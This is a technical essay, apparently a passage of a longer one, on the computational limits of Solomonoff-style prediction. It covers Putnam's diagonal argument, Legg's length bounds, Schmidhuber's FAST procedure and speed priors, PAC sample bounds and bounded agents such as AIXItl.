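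A predictor that succeeds on all polynomial-time sequences needs more than polynomial time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, use this to prove that no polynomial-time program can closely approximate either of two speed priors, which give a program less weight the longer it runs. Both priors predict well on every polynomial-time sequence, so a close approximation would too. But every polynomial-time predictor is wrong at every step on some polynomial-time sequence. Filan and colleagues note a similar result for M, which succeeds on every computable sequence and is not itself computable.

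The reasoning works for any class of sequences broad enough to include the one built from the predictor, but it is less informative about exact limits. If p takes exactly a million steps per prediction, the reversed rule might take a million and ten, which leaves open whether p could cover every rule that takes slightly less than a million. The argument shows that covering a class of hypotheses takes at least about as much computation as running the most computationally demanding of them, but it does not establish how much more is needed.

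A predictor can cover a whole class of hypotheses if it is allowed more computation than they are. Filan and colleagues describe a 1989 result by Vovk that fixes a polynomial limit on a hypothesis's running time and a logarithmic limit on how much of its program it may read. A single polynomial-time predictor then succeeds on every hypothesis within those limits. But that predictor fails for many larger polynomials, so someone has to choose the limit before seeing any data, and success isn't guaranteed if the limit is too low.

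### How long a powerful predictor must be

Legg applies the same construction to program length instead of time. His predictors output a definite bit at each step and have unlimited time, memory and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of its shortest program.

A short predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For instance, one that always answers 0 will learn a sequence of a million random bits followed by 0s forever. Learning every sequence up to a given complexity is much harder. For any predictor p, a program can print p's worst sequence by running p and reversing each answer. This program is a fixed number of bits, c, longer than p. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, its worst sequence must have a complexity above n, so p must be longer than n − c bits.

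About n bits are also enough. Legg's predictor stores h, the number of programs of at most n bits that go on printing forever. For each prediction, it runs all programs of at most n bits until h of them have printed one bit more than the history contains. It then predicts the next bit from the first of these whose output matches the history. Once the history is long enough, only the h programs that print forever can reach the required length, so the predictor can stop running programs when h of them have reached it. For n = 1,000, h takes at most about 1,021 bits to store.

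Although the predictor exists, no program can work out h for every n. Legg also proves that, once n is large enough, a consistent formal system cannot prove of any particular predictor that it learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If such proofs existed for every n, a program could search through all proofs until it found one for a given n, then print the predictor. That program would describe the predictor in a fixed number of bits plus roughly log₂ n to state n, which is far too few for large n because the predictor must have about n bits. Legg puts the threshold at around n = 1,000 for reasonable formal systems.

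A good predictor needs a long program only for sequences that nobody could compute in practice. Legg describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. Given a history of n bits, it runs every program of at most n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit with the first program that fits the history. The sequences that require long predictors are computable in principle, but they all take longer than the 2ⁿ-step limit.

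The short predictor is slow. It runs about 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, which comes to over 4 trillion steps after 20 bits. Legg notes that his lower bound also holds for measures of complexity that count running time, as long as reversing a single bit takes little computation. A short predictor can therefore learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity only if it is slow. He suggests that progress may come from limiting both the sequences and the predictors, and from asking how quickly a predictor learns as well as whether it does. Limiting only the sequences makes the problem trivial, since the slow predictor already solves it.

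### The Solomonoff–Levin escape

Solomonoff's M avoids Putnam's argument by weakening the second condition. Leonid Levin worked out the mathematics around 1970, and Sterkenburg explains the idea with functions on whole numbers. Suppose a program could list every function that some program can compute for all whole numbers. Define a new function whose value at i is the ith function's value at i, plus one. A program could compute this function for all whole numbers too, but it differs from every function on the list, so the list was incomplete.

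The contradiction disappears if programs are allowed to run forever on some inputs, because the ith program may never produce an output on input i, and then there is nothing to add one to. A program can list all the functions that such programs compute by listing all program texts.

Levin's version of M does the same with probabilities. It admits machines that stop printing after a few bits, which causes the shortfall that makes M a semimeasure. It also requires only lower semi-computability, which means that a program can approximate the probabilities from below with estimates that never decrease. Some lower semi-computable semimeasures dominate the whole class, and M is one of them. M therefore covers every hypothesis in its own class, which no computable predictor can do.

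This holds for the probabilities that M gives to whole strings, but a predictor needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x). Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that these ratios are not lower semi-computable. Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof. Suppose some program approximates from below the probability that the next bit is a 1.

1. Run the program in parallel on the histories 1, 11, 111 and so on. The sequence of all 1s is computable, so M learns it, and at some point an estimate exceeds 1/2. The estimates never decrease, so the true probability is above 1/2 as well.
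2. Put a 0 after that history.
3. Add 1s again until another estimate exceeds 1/2. This must happen, because the sequence that continues with 1s forever is also computable. Then add another 0.
4. Repeat this without end.

The resulting sequence is computable, but M assigned a probability below 1/2 to each of its infinitely many added 0s, so M's predictions don't converge on it. Since M is supposed to learn every computable sequence, the assumed program cannot exist.

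This is close to Putnam's original construction, but his second condition was weaker than full computability. It required only that one can compute how many 1s in a row it takes for the predictor to give another 1 a probability above 1/2.

M's predictions are still limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value but may rise and fall on the way. The construction above no longer works, because an estimate above 1/2 may be followed by one below it. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm. One can stop it at any time and read off an answer, which will be close if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is.

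Correcting the shortfall in M's probabilities doesn't make them easier to compute. If one rescales M so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 always add to 1, even the probabilities of whole strings are only limit-computable. Leike and Hutter show that if one instead removes the contribution of every program that stops printing, the result is not even limit-computable for some universal machines.

Sterkenburg shows that there is no best prediction method among all limit-computable rules, either. Putnam's construction also works at that level, using an imaginary device that determines which programs halt, and similar arguments apply at every higher level. He adds that if we give up on computing the ideal, the plain mixture of all computable probability rules would serve just as well, and its probabilities sum to one.

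### Deciding when to stop

Sterkenburg argues that being able to approximate M is not good enough for practical purposes, because someone who has to issue a prediction can't wait forever for better estimates and must at some point use the current one. If a program decides when to do that, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and is no longer universal. If no program can decide, M is not within practical reach.

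Raising the limit as the data come in can be well worth doing, because the sequence on which the predictor fails then takes more computation to produce. But such a sequence still exists, since the rule "calculate for 2ⁿ steps after n bits" is a program, and so is any faster-growing schedule that a person could write down.

### Neth's dilemma

Putnam's construction also explains why, as Neth argues, defenders of M can't appeal both to the long-run agreement between its versions and to computable approximations. The versions agree because any two of them dominate each other and so give probability zero to the same events. A 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins then implies that their predictions converge with probability 1. Computable approximations need not agree in this way. Each one gives probability zero to the infinite sequence that Putnam's construction produces from it, but another approximation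 may give that sequence a positive probability.

In Neth's example, one rule treats every bit as a fair coin toss. Putnam's construction, applied to this rule, produces the sequence of all 0s. A second rule gives that sequence probability 1. After a million 0s, the second rule gives probability 1 to the next twenty bits being 0s, while the first gives this a probability of less than one in a million. More data will never bring the two rules closer. Neth cites a general theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if one rule gives positive probability to an event to which another gives probability 0, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement.

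Neither rule in the example is a serious attempt to approximate M, and Neth deliberately requires only that an approximation be a computable probability rule. Neth therefore shows that agreement isn't guaranteed, but not that sensible approximations will disagree. One could restore the guarantee by accepting only approximations that rule out the same events. Neth replies that all of them would then exclude some computable sequences from the start, which M was designed to avoid. That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a universal prior, but it seems much easier to accept for a predictor with limited computation, which has to exclude some computable sequences anyway.

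A referee suggested to Neth another way out, that a reasoner's real probabilities might be those of M and the approximation only a tool for reporting them. Neth doubts that anyone can have an incomputable prior, since it seems plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable one. But even if a reasoner could have M as its prior, its predictions would come from the approximation, and its losses would depend on those predictions.

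### M as a gold standard

Solomonoff knew that nobody could run his predictor, but he wrote in a 1997 article that it could still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". One could argue that M strikes the best available balance between Putnam's two conditions, since it is nearly computable and covers slightly more than the computable hypotheses. Sterkenburg answers that one could equally say it misses both targets. If both conditions are real requirements, no universal prediction method exists.

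The comparison with M can still be useful after the fact, because M is lower semi-computable. Suppose a predictor loses 700 bits on a 1,000-bit record, and a long search later finds a 300-bit program that prints the whole record. M gives the record a probability of at least 2^−300, so M's loss is at most 300 bits, and the predictor did at least 400 bits worse. That program is also a hypothesis the predictor should have included.

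The comparison can show that a predictor did worse than M, but no calculation can show in general that it did as well, because nobody can tell how far an estimate of M is from the true value. The search may also take far more computation than the predictor had when it made its predictions, so finding the program afterwards doesn't mean that the predictor could have used it.

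## How a computing budget sets the effective width

A search for programs that fit a record could use any amount of computation, so a predictor has to decide how to divide the computation it has. If it uses the simplest division, we can calculate exactly how far the search gets. Doubling the computation then lets the predictor try programs only about one bit longer.

### One bit per doubling

A predictor can't run programs one after another, because the first might never finish. It also doesn't know whether the program it needs is short and slow or long and fast. Levin's search procedure handles both problems by giving every program some time, and shorter programs more. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) adapts it into a procedure called FAST, which generates the outputs of all programs instead of searching for the solution to one problem.

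FAST works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of at most i bits for 2^(i−l) steps, where l is the program's length. In phase 3, for example, the two 1-bit programs get four steps each, the four 2-bit programs get two each, and the eight 3-bit programs get one each. Each length uses eight steps, so the phase takes 24. In general, the 2^l programs of length l together use 2^l × 2^(i−l) = 2^i steps. There are i lengths, so phase i takes i × 2^i steps.

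Let T be the total through phase k:

T = 1×2 + 2×4 + 3×8 + … + k×2^k.

Doubling every term and then subtracting the original sum gives

T = k×2^(k+1) − (2 + 4 + … + 2^k) = 2^(k+1)(k − 1) + 2,

which is the total that Filan and colleagues report. A budget of 10^12 steps completes 33 phases, and a budget of 10^15 completes 43. A thousandfold increase therefore adds ten phases.

| Program length | Steps in phase 33 | Steps in phase 43 |
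|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 8,388,608 | 8,589,934,592 |
| 20 bits | 8,192 | 8,388,608 |
| 28 bits | 32 | 32,768 |
| 33 bits | 1 | 1,024 |
| 43 bits | none | 1 |

A program of l bits that needs t steps finishes in the first phase whose number is at least l + log₂ t, the program's Kt value. After k phases, FAST has completed every computation with a Kt value of at most k, and no others. The predictor's effective width is therefore k, which rises by about one each time the budget doubles. An increase of one makes room for programs that are one bit longer and take the same time, or programs of the same length that take twice as long.

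Each phase of FAST repeats the work of the one before, but Schmidhuber notes that this makes little difference because the earlier phase is only about half as long. In a run of 33 phases, the last takes just over half of all the steps, and avoiding the repetition would gain about one phase. Schmidhuber also gives a lower total of 2^(k+1) steps for k phases. This holds if the programs form a prefix-free code, because the Kraft inequality then limits phase i to 2^i steps. With this lower total, 10^12 steps complete 38 phases and 10^15 complete 48, still a difference of ten.

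The longest program the predictor can use is shorter than the phase number suggests. In phase 33, a 33-bit program gets one step, which isn't enough to read its own text. The longest programs with enough time to do so have 28 bits. A program that prints at most one bit per step also needs at least 1,000 steps to print a 1,000-bit record, and only programs of up to 23 bits get that many. For a million-bit record, the limit is 13 bits. With a fixed total budget, the longest usable program gets about one bit shorter each time the record doubles in length.

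### When it is safe to ignore the rest

If the predictor stops after k phases, the programs it has not evaluated might have changed its predictions. With the Solomonoff prior, it can't rule this out.

A prior that also lowers weights for running time, such as Schmidhuber's speed prior, limits how much later phases can contribute. It multiplies the weight of each program found in phase i by 2^−i. Before this reduction, the programs that print the record in any one phase have a combined weight of at most 1, so all the phases after k together contribute at most 2^−(k+1) + 2^−(k+2) + … = 2^−k.

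Let A be the joint weight that the evaluated programs retain on the record, meaning the sum of each one's prior weight times the probability it gave to the data. The rest then have at most this share of the total:

2^−k / (A + 2^−k).

The full mixture's prediction is a weighted average, so including the unevaluated programs can change the prediction by no more than their share of the weight. If k = 33 and A = 2^−25, that share is at most 1/257, or about 0.4%. If the evaluated programs then give a 90% probability that the next bit is a 1, the full mixture's probability is between 89.6% and 90.1%. If A is instead 2^−40, the share could be as high as 99%, and the full mixture's probability could be almost anything.

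The second case doesn't require an especially long or slow program. A program that first prints the record in phase i also prints it in every later phase, so under this prior an l-bit program contributes about 2^(1−i−l) in total. A 10-bit program that needs 64 steps finishes in phase 16 and contributes 2^−25. A 17-bit program that needs 128 steps finishes in phase 24 and contributes 2^−40. FAST completes the second program nine phases before the budget runs out, but the bound doesn't guarantee that this program outweighs those that would finish after the budget ends. A predictor can therefore run many more programs than it can safely treat as the whole mixture.

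A also shrinks as data accumulate, because each new bit multiplies a hypothesis's contribution by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that bit. A deterministic program that always predicts correctly loses nothing this way, but its contribution still falls under a speed prior because a longer record takes longer to print.

Noise reduces A much faster, even when the predictor has found the right hypothesis. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the true rule's log loss averages about 0.47 bits per toss, so its contribution halves about every two tosses. The predictor must add a phase at least that often, doubling its computation each time, to keep the share that the rest could hold from growing. Filan and colleagues show that keeping the rest below a fraction ε of the total weight S takes log₂(1/(εS)) + 1 phases, rounded down. For ε = 1%, this is 32 phases when S is 2^−25. When S is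 2^−40, it is 47 phases, or about 1.3 × 10^16 steps.

The truncated mixture may still predict well even when the possible share is 99%. That figure assumes the worst case, in which the omitted programs fit the record as well as the prior permits, and most of them probably don't fit it at all. The truncated mixture also keeps its regret bound relative to every hypothesis it includes. But the predictor can no longer be sure that its predictions are close to those of the full prior.

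### The limit set by data

A shortage of data also limits how many hypotheses a predictor can usefully consider, because with enough candidates, some bad ones will fit the data by luck. Learning theorists measure this using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner sees labeled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not, and picks any hypothesis in its class that labels them all correctly.

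Take a hypothesis that is wrong about more than 5% of items. The probability that it labels m independent examples correctly is less than 0.95^m. If the class has N hypotheses, the probability that any bad one survives is therefore at most N × 0.95^m. To keep this below 1%, it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln N + ln 100) / 0.05.

For N = 2^33, this is (22.9 + 4.6) / 0.05, or about 550 examples.

*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind such results. The true hypothesis must be in the class, the labels must contain no errors, and the examples must be drawn independently from one distribution. Even then, the guarantee covers only new items from that distribution. The bits in a sequence usually aren't independent, because later bits depend on earlier ones, so the figure of 550 is only a rough guide to how much data a sequence predictor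 needs.

A rough guide is enough here because the computation needed grows much faster than the number of examples. Doubling the class requires only about 14 more examples, but it doubles the computation for a learner that tries every hypothesis. Going from 2^33 hypotheses to 2^43 takes about 139 more examples and a thousand times the computation. With 10,000 examples, the bound would allow a class of about 2^714 hypotheses, far more than anyone could run one by one.

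The figure of 2^33 is also too high for a budget of 10^12 steps. A program that spends one step on each of 550 examples needs 550 steps, and in phase 33 only programs of up to 23 bits get that many. There are about 2^24 such programs, and the bound requires 425 examples for that number. A predictor with this budget is therefore limited by computation when it has several thousand examples, but by data when it has only 200, because the bound then allows just 220 hypotheses.

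This calculation uses only the number of hypotheses, not their simplicity. Keinath-Esmail and Louis illustrate this with a class defined using special prime numbers and digits of a mathematical function. Someone who knew that the true hypothesis was in this class could learn it from few examples. Learners rarely have such knowledge, but they can start with short hypotheses and allow longer ones until the class includes the true one. Keinath-Esmail and Louis defend simplicity as a practical way to order hypotheses, without claiming that simpler ones are more likely to be true. FAST orders programs similarly, but by Kt cost instead of length alone.

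Weights that fall off with length can partly replace a cut-off here. The calculation above divides the permitted 1% chance of failure equally among the hypotheses. If we instead divide it in proportion to weights of 2^−l, a 20-bit hypothesis that fits needs about 370 examples, however many longer hypotheses the class contains. The longer ones need more examples, and the learner can wait for that data before relying on them.

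The right hypothesis can be hard to find even with enough data. Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out that for some classes, finding the simplest hypothesis that fits is NP-hard, so no known method does it in polynomial time and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Occam algorithms avoid this problem by looking for a reasonably short hypothesis instead of the shortest. Some narrower classes have enough structure that a learner can search them without trying every member, so the rate of one bit per doubling doesn't apply to them.

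### Fixed limits on length and time

FAST gives less time to longer programs. A simpler cut-off gives every program of at most l bits the same t steps. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) defines a mixture of this kind with weights of 2^−length. The mixture dominates every probability rule within these limits, and a prediction takes roughly 2^l × t steps. With l = 20 and t = 1,000,000, that is again about 10^12 steps. Compared with phase 33 of FAST, this cut-off gives a 20-bit program far more time and a 5-bit program far less.

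Hutter's main subject is AIXI, an agent that chooses actions to maximise its expected reward and predicts their effects with a Solomonoff-style mixture. Limiting the hypotheses isn't enough to make such an agent practical, because it would still have to compare every possible sequence of future actions and observations. Hutter notes that in chess the agent would beat any program that searches all moves by brute force within time t, but such programs play very poorly.

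His bounded agent, AIXItl, applies the limits to complete decision programs instead. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. AIXItl then chooses among them as follows:

1. Before acting, it checks every string of a fixed length L to see whether it is a proof that some program never overestimates its expected reward. It keeps the programs that have such a proof.
2. It deletes those longer than l bits.
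3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. If a program gives no answer in time, its estimate counts as zero.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate, observes the result and starts the next cycle.

By this measure, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps, and the initial proof search takes on the order of L² × 2^L. Proofs about a program are typically much longer than the program, so the search is the larger obstacle. Even with proofs of only 100 bits, the search would take about 10^34 steps before the first action. AIXItl can also miss a good program if the program cannot produce a high estimate for its choices, or if no proof within L bits shows that its estimates are never too high.

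Two details also matter for prediction. AIXItl keeps running programs that would have acted differently in the past, because one of them may become the best later. A proof can also connect a short, slow program to a long, fast one, so that a predictor can take the weight from the first and the predictions from the second, as described earlier. Hutter gives the example of two such programs for the digits of π.

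Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, gives a more recent cut-off for prediction alone. The predictor is a mixture of all programs of a fixed length, each limited to t steps and a fixed amount of memory. All the bit strings get equal weight, but the result is still a simplicity prior because a program that uses fewer bits has more versions. If the fixed length is 30 bits and a program uses only the first 20, the other ten can take any value, so the program has 2^10 versions with a combined weight of 2^10 / 2^30 = 2^−20. Bushnaq shows that the mixture's total expected loss is at most that of any program within the limits, plus that program's description length in bits. Unlike the PAC bound, this bound doesn't require independent examples or a true hypothesis in the class.

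The bound is useful only if some program within the limits predicts well. Bushnaq observes that people can predict many things with a practical amount of computation, but says he doesn't know why. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) fixes the program length for a similar practical reason, to obtain a version of the speed prior that a computer can finish calculating.

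Vovk's 1989 class, described earlier, limits how much of its program a hypothesis may read and how many steps it may take. Both limits are functions chosen in advance that grow with the record, and the program itself can be infinitely long. Suppose a hypothesis may read 2 log₂ n bits of its program and take n² steps to assign a probability to a record of n bits. After 1,000 observations, it may read about 20 bits, so there are about a million distinguishable programs. Running them all for a million steps each takes about 10^12 steps.

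The logarithmic limit keeps the total running time polynomial. This example has 2^(2 log₂ n) = n² distinguishable programs, so running all of them takes about n⁴ steps. If hypotheses could read a fixed fraction of n bits, the number of programs would grow exponentially. The logarithmic limit suits a coin with an unknown bias, because the number of digits of the bias that matter for prediction also grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses. But doubling the record to 2,000 bits makes the calculation 16 times as long.

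### Limits set by provable running times

Fixed limits on length and time are somewhat arbitrary, since nobody knows in advance how much will be enough. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) uses proofs differently, with an algorithm that searches for programs together with proofs of how long they take. The algorithm avoids AIXItl's factor of 2^l, but it adds a fixed computing time that Hutter concedes is even larger.

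*Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound* (Zimmermann and Cremers, 2012) adapts this idea to prediction. Its predictor lists the theorems of a chosen axiom system. Some of these theorems state that a function is total, meaning that a program can compute its value for every whole number. After n bits, the predictor takes the functions that its first n theorems have shown to be total and uses their largest value at n as its time limit. This calculation always finishes because each of those functions has a value at n that a program can compute.

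The predictor then runs every program of at most n bits until the program has printed n bits or reached the limit. Programs that have matched the record so far are candidates. The predictor permanently discards any program that prints a wrong bit, and suspends any that runs out of time, setting its weight to zero for now. If a suspended program later catches up with the record, it becomes a candidate again, but the predictor halves its weight each time this happens.

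This is a working version of the reserve described earlier, with a penalty added. If a program keeps falling behind and catching up, the penalty shrinks its weight towards zero. Without the penalty, the program could disturb the predictions each time it returned. Programs that eventually stay within the limit stop losing weight, so any that also fit the data together end up with nearly all the weight.

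Zimmermann and Cremers use this to prove that the predictor learns a sequence if some program generates it with a running time that eventually stays at or below a function the axioms prove total. Stronger axioms allow the predictor to learn more. A weak system called RCA₀ proves that exactly the primitive recursive functions are total. A predictor based on it cannot learn a sequence if every program for that sequence has a running time that grows about as fast as the Ackermann function, the earlier example of a computable function that is not primitive recursive. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, proves the Ackermann function total, so a predictor based on it can learn the sequence. But there are faster-growing computable functions that Peano arithmetic cannot prove total.

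This predictor must still fail on some computable sequence, by Putnam's argument. The theorem implies that every program for that sequence eventually exceeds any time limit the axioms can justify.

Zimmermann and Cremers argue that such sequences need not arise if the environment and the predictor share a clock. Real environments don't pause while a predictor calculates. If the average time to produce a bit stays bounded, the time to produce n bits eventually falls below n², and even RCA₀ can prove that the function n² is total. They add that inserting a signal whenever time passes without a new bit turns any computable sequence into one with a bounded average time per bit.

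This makes the predictor computable, but it still requires a lot of computation. After n observations, the predictor considers all programs of up to n bits, so the number of programs doubles with every bit it sees. After 33 bits, there are already about 17 billion programs. The clock signals can also make the record much longer, since a bit that takes a million steps to produce would follow about a million signals. Zimmermann and Cremers leave efficiency to future research.

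### Programs that must reproduce the data exactly

Zimmermann and Cremers's proof covers only deterministic sequences, and their predictor discards a program after one wrong bit. If no programs remain, it gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. On noisy data, a predictor with a computing limit will soon run out of programs.

Suppose the coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed 1,000 times. Even the most likely record, all heads, has a probability of only about 2^−152. In phase 33 of FAST, fewer than 2^24 programs are short enough to have time to print 1,000 bits, so the probability that any of them prints the actual record is below 2^−128. Yet the rule "heads with probability 0.9" is very short, and it would lose about 469 bits on the record, compared with 1,000 for a predictor that always gives 1/2.

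*More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection to simply adding a resource limit to Solomonoff's method. With a lot of data, it is too hard to find even one program that reproduces all of it, so people ignore most of the data or accept models that get some of it wrong. The post gives the example of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. A simple automaton can predict whether regions of a more complicated one will have similar densities of black cells, without reproducing every cell. A hypothesis class that includes only exact matches would exclude this useful model.

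Requiring exact reproduction causes much less trouble with unlimited computation, because the full mixture includes the samplers described earlier. As a commenter on the post explains, among the samplers that copy their remaining input and match a random record so far, half continue with a 0 and half with a 1. But these programs contain the random bits, so they get longer with every toss. For the biased coin, a typical record of 1,000 tosses needs a program of about 469 bits, even with good compression, and FAST would not have time to print the record with it until about phase 479. A cut-off therefore removes the programs that let an exact-match mixture cope with noise.

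The remedy is to use hypotheses that assign probabilities. Another commenter points out that a probability rule for random bits can stay short however many bits arrive. Adding an error rate also turns a deterministic program into such a rule. With an error rate of 1%, the rule loses about 0.014 bits for each correct prediction and 6.6 bits for each mistake, so no single mistake eliminates it.

Bushnaq's bounded programs likewise output probabilities, so a slow hypothesis can have a fast, approximate substitute within the limits.

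## Speed priors: lowering the weight of slow programs

A fixed time limit can treat programs with nearly the same running time very differently. With a limit of a million steps, a program that needs 999,999 steps keeps its full weight, and one that needs 1,000,001 gets none. A speed prior instead gives every program a nonzero weight that falls gradually as its running time grows.

Schmidhuber based the speed prior on a postulate in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. He proposed that the total prior probability of all data that even the most efficient general procedure can't compute within t steps should be inversely proportional to t, so doubling t halves it. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) requires only that this probability be at most inversely proportional to t.

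Schmidhuber justifies giving slow programs less weight by assuming that a machine with limited resources generates the observations deterministically, so results that are hard to compute should be rarer than easy ones. The usability argument started instead from the predictor's limits. The rate of 1/t comes from FAST, in which each phase takes about twice as many steps as the one before. Schmidhuber gives each phase half the probability of the previous one, so probability is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps.

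Schmidhuber also uses FAST to criticise the Solomonoff prior, M. No program can compute how many phases FAST needs to reach M(x), so he argues that using M is like choosing a phase at random while giving zero probability to every phase number a program could compute. He thinks the probability should go to phases that FAST can reach with finite resources.

### Two penalties for running time

Filan and colleagues call Schmidhuber's prior S_Fast. Its definition is

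S_Fast(x) is the sum of 2^−i × 2^−l over every phase i and every l-bit program that prints x in phase i.

Schmidhuber also gives a randomised procedure, GUESS, whose output begins with x with this probability:

1. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, set a time limit of 2^i steps.
2. Start the universal machine. Each time it asks for an input bit, toss the coin to choose the bit, and halve the time limit.
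3. Stop when the machine has used up its time.

An l-bit program that takes t steps finishes only if the original limit was at least 2^l × t, because GUESS halves the limit l times. The probability of a limit that high is about 1/(2^l × t). The coin must also produce the program's l bits, which has probability 2^(−l). Multiplying these probabilities gives 2^(−2l)/t, and Filan and colleagues prove that S_Fast is the sum of these terms up to a constant factor.

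Length therefore counts twice in S_Fast, once because a long program is unlikely to come up and once because reading it uses up the time limit. The variant that Filan and colleagues propose counts it once:

The speed prior S_Kt assigns a string x the sum of (2^−l)/t over all minimal programs for x, where l is the program's length and t is the number of steps it takes to print x.

A program's Kt value is l + log₂ t, so each term of S_Kt is 2 raised to the negative of that value. One could sample from S_Kt by drawing a time limit that is at least t with probability 1/t and keeping it fixed while the machine reads the program.

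In both priors, a hypothesis is in effect a program together with a time limit. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) describes Schmidhuber's prior as a monkey at a keyboard that first types a maximum running time and then a program.

The two penalties can rank programs differently. The table compares a 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps with a 25-bit program that takes 25 steps. The machine needs a step to read each bit, so the 25-bit program could not take fewer.

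| Program | Weight in M | Weight in S_Kt | Weight in S_Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits, 1,000 steps | 2^−20 | 2^−30.0 | 2^−50.0 |
| 25 bits, 25 steps | 2^−25 | 2^−29.6 | 2^−54.6 |

M ignores running time and gives the shorter program 32 times as much weight as the faster one. S_Kt gives the faster program 1.25 times as much weight as the shorter one, while S_Fast gives the shorter program about 26 times as much as the faster one. Adding one bit to a program lowers its weight as much as doubling its running time in S_Kt, and as much as quadrupling it in S_Fast. Despite its name, S_Fast therefore favours short, slow programs more than S_Kt does.

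### Why slow data and slow programs get little weight

S_Kt satisfies the weaker form of Schmidhuber's postulate, and the proof takes only a few lines:

1. Take a string x that no program prints within t steps. Every program for x then takes longer than t, so an l-bit program adds less than 2^−l/t to S_Kt(x).
2. If x takes too long to print, so does every longer string that begins with x. To avoid counting the same probability twice, keep only the strings at which the limit is first exceeded.
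3. None of these strings is the beginning of another. A monotone machine can't erase its output, so none of their programs is the beginning of another either. By the Kraft inequality, the terms 2^−l add up to at most 1.
4. The total probability is therefore at most 1/t.

Printing n bits takes at least n steps, so under the speed prior all the strings of n bits together have a probability of at most 1/n. At least 99.9% of the prior probability therefore belongs to outputs that end before the thousandth bit. A predictor can work around this by comparing only the two possible next bits and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. But someone who took the prior as a literal statement of belief would expect almost every record to stop early. Schmidhuber accepts this conclusion and applies it to the history of the universe.

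The same kind of inequality shows why fast programs dominate the mixture in the long run. Suppose that an l-bit program prints the first n bits of a sequence in f(n) steps. It adds 2^−l/f(n) to S_Kt. All the programs that take at least g(n) steps add at most 1/g(n) between them. The slow programs' contribution, divided by that of the fast one, is therefore at most

2^l × f(n)/g(n),

which shrinks to zero if g grows faster than f. Schmidhuber had already proved the corresponding result for S_Fast.

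The record may have to be very long before slow programs carry little weight. Suppose a 20-bit program takes n² steps on a record of n bits, and the slow programs take n³ or more. The ratio of the slow programs' total weight to the 20-bit program's weight is then at most 2^20/n. This bound stays above 1 until the record has about a million bits, and it falls to 1% at about 100 million.

We can calculate when a fast program overtakes a shorter, slower one in weight. Suppose that a 10-bit program takes n³ steps to output n bits and a 20-bit program takes n² steps. Both fit the record so far but disagree about the next bit. Under S_Kt, the short program has more weight until the record reaches 1,024 bits, and the fast one has more after that. Under S_Fast, the change comes at about a million bits. Under M, the short program always has 1,024 times the weight of the other. The order changes under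 the speed priors even though both programs still fit the record, because more time limits become too short as the record grows, and the slow program loses more of them.

Filan and colleagues write that S_Fast and S_Kt are the only distributions they know of with both properties, the 1/t bound and the dominance of fast programs. But weights of 2^−l/t² would also have both, by the same proofs, so they don't single out 1/t as the right penalty.

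The choice of machine affects the penalty too. Filan and colleagues assume only that the reference machine can imitate any other with a polynomial slow-down. Suppose a c-bit program makes the reference machine imitate another one but squares the running time. A weight of 2^−l/t on the other machine then becomes 2^−(l+c)/t². For M, changing the machine lowers the weight by at most a constant factor, but for a speed prior that factor can grow with the running time. Schmidhuber argues that his prior still predicts well if the data come from a different computer, because it dominates that computer's version of the prior. The dominance follows directly if imitation slows programs down by a constant factor, but it can fail if the slow-down is polynomial.

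### How much accuracy the penalty costs

For deterministic sequences, the regret bound is l + log₂ t bits under S_Kt and l bits under M. For example, a 20-bit program that prints n bits in n² steps takes 10^12 steps to print a million bits, and log₂ of 10^12 is about 40. S_Kt therefore assigns those million bits a probability of at least about 2^−60. A predictor that always guesses the more probable bit loses at least one bit of log loss on each wrong guess, so it makes at most about 60 mistakes in the million predictions. Under M, the bound would be 20 mistakes.

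A program's running time adds only its logarithm to the bound on the predictor's loss, so the bound remains useful even for some very inefficient programs. A program that takes 2^√n steps on an n-bit record adds √n bits, which is 1,000 bits for a million-bit record. A program that takes 2^n steps adds n bits, which makes the bound useless, because always predicting 1/2 would lose no more.

The main theorem of Filan and colleagues extends the guarantee to noisy data. It requires the true source to be estimable in polynomial time, which roughly means that a polynomial-time program can calculate the probability of any string to within a constant factor. Each prediction has a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The predictor always chooses the prediction with the lowest expected loss under S_Kt.

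Let L be the expected total loss of an informed predictor that knows the true probabilities. Over n observations, the predictor based on S_Kt then has an expected loss that exceeds L by at most

2D + 2√(L × D),

where D grows no faster than a constant times log n. D is the expected regret in log loss relative to the true source, measured with natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.

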